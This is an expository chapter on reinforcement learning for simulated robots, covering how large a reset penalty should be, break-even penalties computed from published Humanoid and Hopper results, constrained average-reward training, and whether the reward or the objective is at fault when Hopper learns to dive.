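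## How large the penalty for a reset should be

In the last section, raising the penalty for a reset to 100 reversed the ranking of two DDPG policies on Humanoid. For any two policies, we can calculate the penalty at which their ranking reverses. A designer who wants the steadier policy to score higher needs a penalty above that value. In theory, a much larger penalty does no harm, but in experiments it sometimes did.

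### The break-even penalty

Suppose one policy falls often and another seldom. Let $r$ be a policy's average reward without any penalty and $f$ its number of falls per step. A penalty of $c$ per fall lowers the average reward to $r - cf$, so the two policies score equally when

$$c^* = \frac{r_{\text{often}} - r_{\text{seldom}}}{f_{\text{often}} - f_{\text{seldom}}} .$$

Below $c^*$ the policy that falls often scores higher, and above it the steadier one does.

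In the invented example from earlier, diving earns 4 per step and ends in a fall every 50 steps, while hopping earns 3 and never falls. The break-even penalty $c^*$ is $(4-3)/(1/50) = 50$. When the steadier policy never falls, $c^*$ is the other policy's extra reward per step multiplied by the number of steps between its falls. A policy that also earned 4 per step but fell only every 500 steps would have a break-even penalty of 500. A penalty just large enough to stop diving may therefore still let a policy that falls less often score higher than hopping.

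Adding a constant to every reward leaves $c^*$ unchanged, because both averages rise by the same amount. Doubling every reward doubles $c^*$, so a penalty of 100 can be severe in one task and trivial in another.

### The break-even penalty on Humanoid

Wan and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic on the continuing Humanoid with reset penalties of 1, 10 and 100. The policy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged a reward of 8.01 per step and needed 163.5 resets in 10,000 steps. The policy trained with a penalty of 100 averaged 7.61 and needed 2.2 resets.

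The figure of 7.61 leaves out the penalty, while 8.01 probably includes it, as explained earlier. Adding the penalties back gives $8.01 + 10 \times 0.01635$, or about 8.17, and so

$$c^* \approx \frac{8.17 - 7.61}{0.01635 - 0.00022} \approx 35 .$$

If 8.01 already left out the penalty, the break-even penalty is about 25. Wan and colleagues don't calculate one, so both values are estimates from their published averages. Both lie between 10 and 100, which fits the robots' learned behavior, since they fell often with a penalty of 10 and almost never with 100. The estimate has a standard error of about 14, mostly because the 7.61 is uncertain, so the break-even penalty is clearly below 100 but less clearly above 10.

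The next table scores all three policies at each penalty, on the assumption that 8.01 includes the cost.

| Penalty in training | Average reward without penalties | Resets in 10,000 steps | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 | Score at penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64 | 215.3 | 7.62 | 7.42 | 5.49 |
| 10 | 8.17 | 163.5 | 8.16 | 8.01 | 6.54 |
| 100 | 7.61 | 2.2 | 7.61 | 7.61 | 7.59 |

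The policy trained with a penalty of 1 earned less reward and fell more often than the one trained with a penalty of 10, so it scores lower at every penalty, including 1. The penalty evidently affects how well the algorithm learns, as well as which policy is best.

The break-even penalty also depends on the steady policy chosen for comparison. The episodic Humanoid policy hardly ever fell but averaged only 6.16, and its break-even penalty is about 124. The policy trained with a penalty of 100 is nearly as steady and much faster, so a much smaller penalty makes it the better choice.

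Hopper needs a larger penalty. With a penalty of 100, Soft Actor-Critic's policy still fell 35 times in 10,000 steps, and its reward averaged 4.26 per step before penalties. The episodic policy fell 11 times and averaged about 3.97. The two policies would break even at a penalty of about 120, with a standard error of 35, so 100 may have been too small to make the slower hop worthwhile.

The break-even penalty is thus about four steps' reward on Humanoid and nearly 30 on Hopper. Adamczyk and colleagues' rule of ten steps' reward per fall would be above the break-even on Humanoid and below it on Hopper. Their agent still earned high returns on Hopper, though, so these values don't carry over from one algorithm to another.

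### When a larger penalty helps and when it hurts

Suppose a learner always found the policy with the best average reward, penalties included. Let policy 1 be the best at penalty $c_1$ and policy 2 the best at a larger penalty $c_2$. Then

$$r_1 - c_1 f_1 \ge r_2 - c_1 f_2 \quad\text{and}\quad r_2 - c_2 f_2 \ge r_1 - c_2 f_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(c_2 - c_1)(f_1 - f_2) \ge 0$, so policy 2 can't fall more often than policy 1. The first inequality then implies that policy 2 can't earn more reward before penalties either. For a perfect learner, a larger penalty therefore either reduces both falls and reward or changes neither.

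Real learners often broke this rule. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the number of resets fell in 15 of their 20 combinations of robot and algorithm but rose in the other five. Average reward, excluding penalties, rose in nine of the 20, and in five of those nine the rise was more than twice its standard error. These algorithms maximise discounted reward, so the rule doesn't apply to them exactly, but some of the gains were large. With TD3 on Humanoid, average reward rose from 6.21 to 7.78 per step while resets fell from 275 to 5.5. With PPO on Ant, it rose from 2.34 to 4.08 while resets fell from 205 to 5.5.

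Wan and colleagues therefore call the reset cost a "solution parameter" as well as part of the problem. The designer may have to tune it like a learning rate, even if the real-world cost of a fall is known. Wan and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

Raising the penalty can also produce a worse policy. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, PPO's reward on Humanoid dropped from 7.66 to 6.28 per step, and the policy still fell 112 times in 10,000 steps. Even if both policies were scored with a penalty of 100, the one trained at 1 would score higher, at 5.64 compared with 5.16.

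On Ant, the three algorithms that learn from stored records all lost reward when the penalty was 100. TD3 dropped from 6.88 to 4.33 per step, DDPG from 7.13 to 4.60, and Soft Actor-Critic from 7.61 to 6.67. TD3 and DDPG also fell slightly more often. The lower reward can't be a sensible trade of speed for safety. With a penalty of 1, TD3's Ant fell only 2.4 times in 10,000 steps, so there were hardly any falls to prevent.

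Hisaki and Ono found the same sensitivity on Ant with RVI-SAC, their average-reward version of Soft Actor-Critic. They tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500, and 10 gave the highest return.

Average-reward TRPO was much less sensitive to the penalty. Its returns changed little on Ant and HalfCheetah, and on Humanoid only the very large penalties of 200 and 500 lowered them. Even at those values, it outperformed ordinary TRPO. Some insensitivity is expected, because a robot that has stopped falling no longer incurs the penalty, and any penalty above the break-even value leads to the same best policy. For the same reason, the losses at 200 and 500 probably come from the learning process rather than from a change in the best policy.

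TRPO learns only from fresh data, which might explain why it coped better than RVI-SAC on Ant. PPO also uses fresh data, and it too did better on Ant with the larger penalty. But on Humanoid, a penalty of 100 lowered PPO's reward and raised TD3's, so the type of algorithm doesn't reliably predict the effect.

A large penalty may hinder learning early in training, when the robot falls every few dozen steps whatever it does. With a fall every 50 steps, a penalty of 500 lowers the average reward by 10 per step, far more than the robot can gain from speed, so it gains more by delaying the fall than by moving forward. Once it can stand, it has little reason to try walking. If walking adds a risk of one fall in 500 steps, the same penalty lowers the average reward by 1 per step, and a Hopper has to move at more than 1 metre per second to make up for it. None of these experiments tests this explanation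 directly, although Bora's humanoid behaved in a similar way, keeping both feet on the ground to avoid a penalty for falling.

### Penalties chosen by hand

Farrahi and Mahmood set the penalty separately for each robot. Besides the 500 that stopped the diving on Hopper, they used 100 on Walker2d and 50 on both Ant and Humanoid. They also removed the survival bonus for every robot. They don't derive the numbers or give a rule for choosing them.

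The penalty for a reset cancels the reward for moving 4 metres on Hopper, 0.8 on Walker2d, 2.5 on Ant and 0.6 on Humanoid. Ant and Humanoid have the same penalty of 50, but Ant's steps last 0.05 seconds and Humanoid's 0.015, so a metre earns only 20 in reward on Ant and about 83 on Humanoid.

The value of 50 for Humanoid is also above the break-even point of about 35 calculated from Wan and colleagues' data. Removing the survival bonus takes away an implicit penalty of up to 5 per fall, which is too little to change that.

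In an appendix, Farrahi and Mahmood compare the continuing and episodic versions at several other penalties. They score these runs on the modified reward, which includes the penalty, so the plots can't show which penalty works best. A policy that falls once per attempt would score 450 lower at a penalty of 500 than at 50, even though it behaves the same.

### A limit on falls instead of a fixed penalty

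Hisaki and Ono let the algorithm find the penalty. The designer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the number of falls per step, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit:

$$\max_\pi\; r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\pi) \le \epsilon .$$

Here $r(\pi)$ contains no penalty. The standard way to handle such a limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets a price on exceeding it:

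$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(f(\pi) - \epsilon\big) .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that maximises $r(\pi) - \lambda f(\pi)$. This is the average reward with a penalty of $\lambda$ per fall. The multiplier is therefore the reset penalty itself, and the algorithm only has to adjust it until the robot keeps to the limit. (The paper's main text prints the last term with the wrong sign, which would make the penalty grow for ever. The update rule in its appendix is correct.)

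RVI-SAC repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores a record of the step, with a mark if the robot fell.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored records and subtracts the current penalty from the reward in each record marked as a fall. Old falls therefore count at today's penalty, not at the one that applied when they happened.
3. The main critics learn from these rewards, minus an estimate of the average reward and without a discount factor.
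4. A separate, smaller critic learns from a different signal, which is 1 on a fall and 0 otherwise. The long-run average of this signal is the number of falls per step.
5. The policy shifts towards actions that the main critics rate highly, as in ordinary Soft Actor-Critic.
6. The penalty goes up if the estimated number of falls per step, $\hat f$, is above the limit, and down if it is below.

With a step size $\eta$, the last step amounts to

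$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat f - \epsilon)\big) .$$

Steps 3 and 4 both need an average, which the algorithm estimates from the critics. Average-reward values are fixed only up to a constant, so RVI-SAC chooses the constant that makes the mean of the critic's values equal the average reward. The mean over a batch of values then gives an estimate of the average. Because this estimate varies from batch to batch, the algorithm keeps a running estimate and moves it only 0.5% of the way towards each new one. Without this smoothing, RVI-SAC did much worse on Ant.

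Counting the falls in the stored records would be simpler than training another critic, but it would overestimate how often the current policy falls, because many of those records come from older policies that fell more often. The penalty would then be too high.

The Humanoid policies trained with penalties of 10 and 100 in the table above show how the adjustment works. Suppose the limit is 0.001, or one fall per 1,000 steps. The policy trained at 10 falls about 16 times as often as that, so the penalty would rise. Once the penalty passed the break-even of about 35, the policy trained at 100 would become the better one. That policy falls less often than the limit allows, so the penalty would drop again. If these were the only two policies available, the penalty would stay near 35, and the robot could use the policy trained at 10 on about 5% of its steps without exceeding the limit on average.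 A real learner has many policies in between and may settle on one of those.

### What the designer still has to choose

The limit doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, which is its main advantage over a fixed penalty. But somebody still has to choose it. Hisaki and Ono used 0.001, or one fall per 1,000 steps, for all four robots that can fall. That allows a fall every 8 seconds on Hopper and Walker2d, every 15 seconds on Humanoid and every 50 seconds on Ant.

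That limit is looser than it may seem. If a robot has a 0.001 probability of falling on each step, it completes 37% of its 1,000-step attempts, and its average attempt lasts about 632 steps. Its episodic return would be more than a third lower than that of a robot that earned the same reward per step and never fell. A designer who cares about episodic return would probably want a lower limit.

If the limit is so strict that no policy the robot can learn satisfies it, the penalty keeps rising and may cause the same trouble as a large fixed penalty. This can happen temporarily at the start of training, when every policy falls a lot. If the robot would stay within the limit even without a penalty, the penalty drops to zero. The designer also has to choose how quickly the penalty adjusts and which states count as a fall.

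RVI-SAC did well against discounted Soft Actor-Critic, and it beat ARO-DDPG, Saxena et al.'s average-reward version of DDPG, on all six standard robots. On the four robots that can fall, it still beat ARO-DDPG when both used the same automatic penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the result.

The evidence for the automatic penalty is narrower. It was compared with fixed penalties only on Ant, where a good fixed value existed. Hisaki and Ono report returns and average rewards, but not how often the trained robots fell or what penalties the algorithm produced. We therefore don't know how closely the robots kept to the limit, or whether the penalty on Hopper was close to the 500 that Farrahi and Mahmood chose by hand.

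### Letting the agent decide when to reset

In all these experiments, the simulator reset the robot as soon as it fell. Wan and colleagues also tried tasks in which the agent decided when to reset. They removed the automatic resets and gave the policy one more output, the probability of a reset on the current step. A fallen robot then stayed on the ground until the agent reset it.

Letting the agent choose when to reset means it can, in principle, avoid unnecessary resets, but a large penalty can also deter it from resetting when it needs to. A fallen Hopper that can't get up earns almost nothing. If it resets and then earns 4 per step by running normally, it makes up for a penalty of 10 in about three steps. But with a discount factor of 0.99, all the reward after a reset is worth only about $4/(1-0.99) = 400$, so if the penalty were 500, the agent would do better to stay on the ground forever.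 With automatic resets, a penalty of 500 doesn't have this effect, because the agent can't refuse the reset.

Wan and colleagues had to limit the agents' exploration to make these tasks learnable. An agent that picks actions at random would reset on half of all steps and rarely get far from the starting pose, so they made resets rarer in the initial random phase and tried much smaller amounts of noise on the reset output. With its usual randomness setting, Soft Actor-Critic still reset very often at the end of training.

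In many cases the agents earned about the same average reward as under automatic resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse. DDPG averaged 4.10 per step, compared with 6.12 under automatic resets and about 4.6 for random actions. It reset on nearly a third of steps, although this varied enormously between runs. If the 4.10 includes the penalty of 10 per reset, the penalties took away about 3.1 per step, and the average without them would be about 7.2. Wan and colleagues suspect that Humanoid's much larger range of states made the task too hard. Judging by the reset counts, some of the agents also seem never to have learned to avoid resetting.

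## Is the reward at fault, or the objective?

A large enough reset penalty in the reward stops Hopper from diving, and so does switching the objective back to episodic return. Since either change works, the experiments don't show whether the reward or the objective was at fault. The researchers who ran them interpret the results in four different ways.

### Four readings of the dive

Farrahi and Mahmood blame "a faulty environment reward function". They regard hopping forward as the core problem, and they treat episodes, resets, starting positions and the terms of the reward as accessories that help current algorithms learn it and that a designer can vary without changing the core problem. On this view, a reward that stops leading to hopping when episodes are removed never described hopping properly. It worked only because falling ended the episode, which acted as a penalty whose size nobody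 had chosen.

Wan and colleagues think neither the reward nor the objective has to be at fault. A robot that learns when to fall may collect more reward overall than one that avoids falling "at all costs". If rewards after a fall matter, the designer can treat the fall as another transition and choose how much to penalize it, which an episodic task doesn't allow.

Zhang and Ross start from a goal stated in words, to run as fast as possible without falling. They represent the requirement not to fall with a penalty of 100 per fall. They hold that the reset scheme "does not change the underlying goal of the task".

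Sharma and colleagues say the right score depends on the circumstances and on how people will use the robot. They give the example of a robot that sorts trash in a facility where resets are easy to arrange. It can keep practising at work, so its lifetime average is a sensible score even if it needs many attempts to learn.

### A robot that breaks and a game that restarts

Two hypothetical cases help test these readings. In one, a robot's first fall wrecks it. In the other, a game restarts instantly and without penalty, and the player wants to score as many points as possible in an hour.

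Farrahi and Mahmood's reading fits the fragile robot, because the reward leaves out a loss that the owner bears. It doesn't fit the game, where losing quickly and starting again may be the best way to score. In that case, a penalty of 500 per restart would be the fault. Their verdict on Hopper therefore depends on their assumption that the designer wanted hopping, which is reasonable given the robot's name but isn't part of the reward function.

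Wan and colleagues' reading fits the game but not the fragile robot, which gets no reset. If the owner keeps spare robots, the reading does apply, and the reset cost is the price of a new robot. Even a free reset doesn't guarantee that the reading fits, because later rewards don't matter to a player who wants a record score in a single game.

Adding a reset cost doesn't change the fragile robot's goal, which already includes not falling. In the game, however, it changes the goal because it can change which policy is best.

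There are two cases in which Zhang and Ross's claim is mathematically exact. If all attempts have the same length, the penalty lowers every average reward equally and no ranking changes. The other case concerns discounted return. Let $V^*$ be the best discounted return from a fresh start in the episodic version. In the continuing version, a fall costs the robot $c$ but also gives it a fresh start worth $\gamma V^*$. If the designer sets

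$$c = \gamma V^* ,$$

the two cancel, and both versions have the same best policies. With hopping worth 300 at $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the earlier invented example, that penalty is 297. But nobody knows $V^*$ before training, and policies short of the best may still rank differently.

Sharma and colleagues' interpretation holds up in both tests. A fragile robot that trains in a simulator needs a good return from a fresh start, while a player who learns during the hour needs a good lifetime average. The interpretation holds up partly because it is a weaker claim than the others. Sharma and colleagues use the same reward function in both evaluations, so if that function leaves out the damage from a wreck, both scores do too.

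The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they take different parts of the task as given. Farrahi and Mahmood start from the intended behaviour and adjust the reward, while Wan and colleagues start from the rewards and accept the behaviour that maximises them.

### One reward function, several tasks

We can't tell from the reward function alone which reading is right, because the same rewards favour different behaviours under different objectives. The next table extends the earlier invented example, in which hopping earns 3 per step and diving earns 4 per step for 50 steps.

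| What counts | Hopping | Diving | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per attempt, limit of 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 200 | Hopping |
| Total per attempt, limit of 60 steps | 180 | 200 | Diving |
| Average reward, instant restarts | 3 | 4 | Diving |
| Average reward, resets of 100 steps, limit of 1,000 | 2.73 | 1.33 | Hopping |
| Average reward, no restart after a fall | 3 | 0 | Hopping |
| Discounted total up to the fall, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 300 | 158 | Hopping |
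| Discounted total up to the fall, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 30 | 40 | Diving |

The robot and its rewards are the same in every row. Only the objective, the treatment of resets and the horizon change, so they are as much a part of the task specification as the reward is.

The horizon matters even for a robot that can't restart. Suppose a fragile Hopper earns 4 per step by hopping, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fall on each step, or 1 per step by standing still in complete safety. Over a service life of $N$ steps, hopping earns about

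$$400{,}000\,\big(1 - e^{-N/100{,}000}\big)$$

and standing earns $N$. Hopping is better for a service life of up to about 390,000 steps, or 52 minutes. For anything longer, the robot should stand still. Nobody could work that out from the reward function without knowing how long the robot has to last.

A bad policy may also be the algorithm's fault. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward, which doesn't change how policies rank in a continuing task, performance collapsed. On the continuing Humanoid with automatic resets, PPO lost 46% of its lead over a random policy, and the other three algorithms did worse than random. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward removed the damage. It's therefore worth checking whether a better policy would have scored higher before blaming the reward or the objective. In the case of the diving Hopper, it usually would not have, since the diving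 robot earned more reward per step than the episodic one in most runs.

### Rankings that no reward can produce

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that adjusting the reward cannot produce every ranking of policies, whether the objective is average or discounted reward. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One way can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

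Two of their propositions are directly relevant to the dispute. In both, "Markov rewards" means discounted return with a constant $\gamma$ below 1 and a reward that depends only on the latest transition.

- There is a ranking that average reward can express and Markov rewards cannot.
- There is a ranking that Markov rewards can express and average reward cannot.

The counterexample for the first proposition could describe a fragile robot. The robot starts in a working state, where one action keeps it working and another breaks it permanently. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that its policy chooses the breaking action on each step. The desired ranking places the policy with $\alpha = 0$ first and all policies with $\alpha > 0$ tied below it.

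To get this ranking from average reward, give 1 on each step that begins in the working state and 0 otherwise. The robot is still working after $t$ steps with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, so the average reward is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}(1-\alpha)^t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \alpha = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } \alpha > 0. \end{cases}$$

With the same rewards, the discounted return is $1/(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 for a robot that never breaks and about 99 for one with $\alpha = 0.0001$. No other choice of rewards can make all the policies with $\alpha > 0$ tie while giving the policy with $\alpha = 0$ a different return, because discounted return always changes continuously with $\alpha$.

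Average reward can therefore express an absolute ban on breaking, but the ban may be stricter than the owner wants. A robot that lasts a century on average before breaking scores 0, the same as one that breaks on its first step.

The proposition is about discounting and doesn't extend to every episodic task. Suppose the robot gets −1 when it breaks and 0 on every other step, with no discounting and no time limit. Any robot with $\alpha > 0$ eventually breaks and has a return of −1, while one with $\alpha = 0$ has a return of 0, which is the desired ranking. A time limit makes that ranking impossible again, because the return over a fixed number of steps is also continuous in $\alpha$.

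For the second proposition, an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, each of which takes two steps to reach the same final state, where the agent stays forever. The desired ranking puts the upper path first. The average reward of both policies equals the final state's reward per step, so they tie for every possible reward function. With discounting, rewarding only the first step of the upper path with 1 produces the desired ranking. This strengthens the earlier point about starts with low reward, because changing the reward cannot fix the ranking under average reward, which leaves only a change in how resets are treated.

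Subramani and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state. The impossibility results still hold if policies can use memory. But the comparison doesn't cover how hard each objective is to optimise, which may matter more to someone choosing an algorithm.

### When a goal can become a reward

These results start from a ranking of policies, whereas the "reward hypothesis", which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, starts from goals. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is true.

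They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Their first four axioms are the standard ones for rational choice:

1. Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
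3. Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with any third distribution doesn't change which is preferred.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom is new. Write $t \cdot A$ for the distribution A with transition $t$ placed in front of every history. For each transition there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

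$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A ,$$

where $\sim$ means indifference. In words, putting $t$ first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by $\gamma(t)$.

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each transition, and a utility $u$ with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

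$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h) ,$$

such that A is at least as good as B exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The discount is the one in the fifth axiom, and the reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

The discount can thus differ between transitions, whereas most algorithms use a single $\gamma$. Bowling and colleagues point out that the preference determines whether the objective is discounted, episodic or average reward, so the designer can't choose the reward first and the objective afterwards.

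Their theorem reduces the dispute over Hopper to how one transition, the fall, is discounted. With the same invented rewards, a discount of 1 on every ordinary step and a discount of $g$ on a fall, hopping has earned $3n$ after $n$ steps. If $g = 0$, diving never earns more than 200, so hopping leads from step 67 onwards. If $g = 1$, diving earns 4 per step forever and always leads. For any $g$ below 1, diving can earn at most $200/(1-g)$, which hopping eventually overtakes. With $g = 0.99$, the maximum is 20,000, and hopping passes it after 6,667 steps.

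So with these rewards, diving is the better policy in the long run only if rewards after a fall matter exactly as much as rewards before it. A value of 0.99 also describes a robot with a 1% chance of breaking in each fall, and even that small risk makes hopping better over a long enough life.

A designer can express a dislike of falls through this discount, as an episodic task does, or through the reward for the same transition, as a reset penalty does. The two generally aren't interchangeable, because a given preference determines both the discount and the reward, up to the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward would also change the preference, because the histories being compared can differ in length.

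Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if its expected sum of rewards eventually becomes higher and stays higher. With a discount of 1 throughout, they prove that the policy with the higher average reward eventually stays ahead, or the one with the higher bias if the averages are equal. Their criterion therefore ranks the upper path in the example above over the lower path, because the upper path stays 1 ahead forever. This does not contradict Subramani and colleagues, who use only the long-run average.

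### Goals that break the axioms

A strict limit on falls can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained objectives in general. In an invented example, a designer allows at most 0.5 falls per attempt on average and wants the highest reward within that limit. Policy A earns 5 with no falls, and policy B earns 10 with one fall, so the designer prefers A. If each policy is mixed half and half with a third that earns 0 and never falls, the A mixture earns 2.5 with no falls and the B mixture earns 5 with 0.5 falls. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer now prefers the B mixture. By the theorem, no reward function can reproduce this preference. A penalty that adjusts itself during training, as in Hisaki and Ono's algorithm, can still find a good policy within the limit, but it doesn't rank all policies as the designer would.

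Completeness is also open to doubt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose outcomes are incomparable or incommensurable, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. A designer who can't say how many metres of progress would make up for an injured bystander has a goal of this kind. Any finite reset penalty would set an exchange rate between the two that the designer doesn't accept.

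This objection is weak for Hopper, where distance and falls are easy to trade off. It matters more for robots that work near people.

### What to write down before training

A designer should first write down the goal in words and what happens after a fall in real use. The other entries in the table follow from these two, and the table lists them for the fragile robot and the game.

| Entry | Robot that a fall wrecks | Game with free restarts |
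|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cover as much ground as possible in 100 hours of service | Score as many points as possible in an hour |
| Reward | Distance covered, with 0 for standing still | Points scored |
| Objective | Total up to the first fall or the end of service | Average reward |
| After a real ending | Nothing | A new game at once |
| Reset cost | None, because the lost distance already counts | None |
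| Time limit in training | An interruption | An interruption |
| Rewards while learning | Don't count if it learns in a simulator | Count if the player learns during the hour |
| Behaviours to rank by hand | A steady walk above a sprint that soon ends in a fall | Short games with more points per minute above long, careful ones |

Anything added only to help the algorithm belongs on a separate list, which usually includes the discount factor and may include a survival bonus or a training penalty. The final test should leave these out, as Zhang and Ross did with their reset cost.

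The last row of the table gives a check that needs no training. The designer estimates each behaviour's reward and length, calculates its score under the chosen objective, and compares the resulting order with the ranking made by hand. In the continuing Hopper, a hop at the benchmark's threshold earns 3.8 per step. A dive that earns 4 per step would score higher, so a designer who had ranked hopping first would know that the reward, the objective or the treatment of falls had to change.
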